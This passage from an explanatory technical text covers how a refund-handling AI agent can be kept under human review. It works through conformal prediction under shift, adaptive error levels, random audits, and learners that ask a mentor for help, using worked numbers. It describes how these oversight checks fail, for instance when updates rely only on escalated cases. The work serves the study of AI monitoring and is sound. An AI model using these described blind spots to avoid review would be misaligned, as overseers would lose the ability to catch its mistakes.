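Suppose gifts rise from a fifth of requests in autumn to half in January. At the earlier miss rates of 30% on gifts and 5% on ordinary returns, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 17.5%. To correct for this, each gift in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each ordinary return gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Gifts then count for half the calibration set, so the cutoff rises enough to bring the overall miss rate back to about 10%. The estimate becomes less precise, because 100 past requests with these weights are equivalent to only about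 64 equally weighted ones.

The guarantee requires correct weights. Engineers often estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no labels. If the classifier gives an input a probability g of being new, the weight is proportional to g/(1 − g). The guarantee also requires that every kind of new input appears in the old population, and that each answer to a given input stays equally likely to be right.

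A rise in gifts fits these assumptions well, but licence-key claims have no past equivalents to weight. If the classifier recognises them as new, their own weight becomes so large that no cutoff satisfies the formula. The system then keeps every answer as plausible and escalates, which is the safe outcome. The method fails when the return window shrinks, because the inputs are as common as before, so every weight stays at 1 and the cutoff doesn't move. It also fails on convincing false claims, because a request with the same wording is now less likely to be honest.

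### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that works without knowing what has changed. Adaptive conformal inference updates the error level after every case:

next error level = current error level + γ × (α − miss).

Here α is the target error level and γ is the step size. "Miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the error level by 0.045 and a correct set raises it by 0.005. Lowering the error level produces larger sets and more escalations. Nine correct sets cancel one miss, so the error level stops drifting only when the sets miss 10% of the time.

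The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent. Adding up the updates over T cases shows that the actual miss rate differs from the target by the total change in the error level divided by γT. The error level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the sets contain every answer and never miss, which raises the level, and above 1 they are empty and always miss, which lowers it. If the error level starts at 10%, the miss rate over 1,000 cases is therefore within 1.9 percentage points of the target.

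This is only an average, so an over-cautious week can offset a bad one.

The update requires knowing whether the set contained the right answer, but nobody at the refund desk checks the requests that the agent decides alone. Reviewers provide answers only for escalated requests, whose sets contain two or three options and so rarely miss the right one. If the shop updates the error level using only those requests, and their sets miss 2% of the time, the error level rises by an average of 0.004 per update. As it rises, the sets shrink and the agent decides more requests alone, even if its mistakes on such requests are increasing. Complaints can't replace the missing checks, because a customer who receives a refund by mistake is unlikely to report it.

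### Random audits

The shop can estimate how accurate its accepted decisions are by having staff review a random sample. Suppose the agent is normally wrong on 2% of the requests it scores above 0.97. If staff use 20 of the 50 spare review slots each day to audit these requests, they will have 140 results after a week. They should find about 3 mistakes if the error rate is still 2%, and about 8 if it has risen to 6%.

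If the shop investigates whenever it finds at least six mistakes in a week, it will raise a false alarm in about 6% of normal weeks. If the error rate rises to 6%, it will detect the rise in about 85% of weeks. One day's audits are too few to be useful, because even at that error rate there is a 29% chance of finding no mistakes in 20 audits.

On average, each audit costs $6, including the reviewer's own mistakes, and saves 80 cents by catching the agent's mistakes. The 140 audits cost the shop a net $728. If the agent accepts 400 such requests a day, a rise in its error rate from 2% to 6% costs $640 a day. A week of audits saves more than it costs if it helps the shop end the problem two days sooner.

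Audits need more care than ordinary reviews. If auditors get 5% of cases wrong, they will disagree with the agent on about 10 of the 140 requests when the agent's error rate is 2%, and on about 15 when it is 6%. At the 2% rate, most of the disagreements would be the auditors' mistakes. A second person can check each disagreement, but this doesn't reveal mistakes that the agent and the auditor both make.

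The results can also supply the missing outcomes for adaptive conformal inference if staff sample from all requests, but at 20 samples a day, 1,000 updates would take 50 days.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses similar random checks in an algorithm for an agent that learns from a mentor. In part of the algorithm, the agent asks the mentor with the same probability at every step, however familiar the situation. The number of mistakes found, divided by that probability, equals the true total on average. If the shop audits one in 20 of its confident decisions, each mistake it finds represents about 20 in total.

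### Learners that know what they know

Audits measure mistakes that are already happening. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will call a reviewer before making a serious mistake, as long as the theorems' assumptions hold.

In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh introduced a framework called "knows what it knows". For each input, the learner must either give an answer within a set tolerance of the right one or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it receives the right answer or an observation that helps it estimate that answer. A problem is learnable if, with high probability, the learner never gives an answer outside the tolerance, and if the number of times it says "I don't know" has a limit that doesn't depend on how many inputs arrive or in what order.

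The simplest such learner starts with a finite list of possible rules and keeps those that agree with every answer it has received. It uses the remaining rules' result when they all give the same one, and asks when they don't. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules asks at most N − 1 questions.

Suppose the shop's return window is 14, 21, 30 or 60 days, and the agent doesn't know which. It asks the reviewer about a return on day 20, which would be allowed under every window except the 14-day one. If the reviewer approves, three windows remain possible, and the agent can approve any return up to day 21 without help. It will need at most two more questions to identify the window.

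The guarantee holds only if the right rule is on the list and never changes. If the window is really 45 days, an approval on day 40 leaves only the 60-day rule, and the agent then wrongly approves a return on day 50 without asking. If the shop cuts its window from 30 days to 14 after the agent has ruled out 14, the agent will keep approving returns on day 20.

### Asking in proportion to disagreement

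Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove results for an agent that imitates a person whose choices may vary. The agent starts with a list of models of that person and a prior weight for each, then updates the weights whenever the person acts. At each step, it does the following:

1. Rank the models by weight, and keep those with at least a fraction β of the combined weight of themselves and every model ranked above them.
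2. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and ask the person with whatever probability is left over.

The chance of asking is therefore 1 minus the sum of the lowest probabilities. Suppose there are three leading models of a refund reviewer:

| | Full refund | Partial refund | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
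| Model A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Lowest | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.40, so the agent asks 60% of the time. If all three models gave identical probabilities, the sum would be 1 and the agent would never ask, even if every answer were equally likely.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent comes to act like the person while asking less and less often. They also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person making every decision, it stays unlikely with the agent in charge, although the limit on its probability is much weaker. These results hold even if the agent gets only one attempt and an early mistake changes everything that follows.

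The main assumption is that one of the models on the list describes the person exactly. The chance that this model always stays among the leading ones is at least 1 − β/w, where w is its prior weight, so β must also be well below w. If w is 0.01 and β is 0.0001, that chance is at least 99%.

The proven limit on questions is far too loose for planning a staff rota. With those values and three possible actions, it would allow more than 7 quadrillion steps at which the agent was certain to ask. The agent asked far less often in a simulation, where it chose types of restaurant for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the employee it was imitating. Over 20 runs of about 12,300 recommendations each, it asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

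A refund reviewer is harder to describe exactly because staff get tired, interpret policies differently and make exceptions for reasons nobody writes down. Cohen and colleagues admit the assumption is unrealistic in many settings. Their list can include models of a person whose rules change, so the theorem could cover a switch to a shorter return window if one model predicted it. But a list long enough to include every possibility gives the true model a tiny prior weight, which weakens the guarantees. The agent also copies the person's mistakes, so it will learn to accept the false claims that staff accept.

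### Asking when no similar case exists

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity to past cases instead of a weighted list of models. They study irreversible mistakes, and want the agent's total chance of making one to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" first proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, so that the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. The agent never gets an answer for most sections and has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses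 add up.

Success becomes possible with two further assumptions. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It must also be nearly safe to copy the mentor's action from a similar case, so that

change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe ≤ L × distance between the cases,

where L is a constant. The agent then works as follows:

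1. A learned policy proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar stored case in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If that case is further away than a set distance, the agent asks, follows the mentor's answer and stores the new case.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random so that the policy keeps learning. Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to tasks in which each action affects what happens next and the agent can't start over. They proved that the agent's average reward approaches at least the mentor's.

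This procedure handles the first licence-key claim well. The agent proposes a refund, finds no similar request that a reviewer approved, and asks for review even if its confidence is 0.97. Return deadlines are harder because, with a 14-day window, returns on days 14 and 15 look almost identical but need opposite decisions. The shop could add a feature that records whether a return is on time, but someone would have to update it whenever the window changed. Otherwise, after a cut from 30 days to 14, the agent would compare a day-20 return with the many approved before the cut and approve it too. The theorem excludes this case by assuming the mentor's policy is fixed.

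The agent may also have to ask too many questions. In the 2025 result, the upper limit on questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a case. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with a hundred. A refund desk that reviewed 93% of its requests would gain little from an agent. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with past data, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

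They also point out that their algorithm needs a perfect measure of similarity, which is like having a perfect novelty detector. Fang and colleagues proved that no detector can learn to recognise every kind of novel input from familiar examples alone. The shop can therefore rely on this guarantee only for changes that its similarity measure detects.
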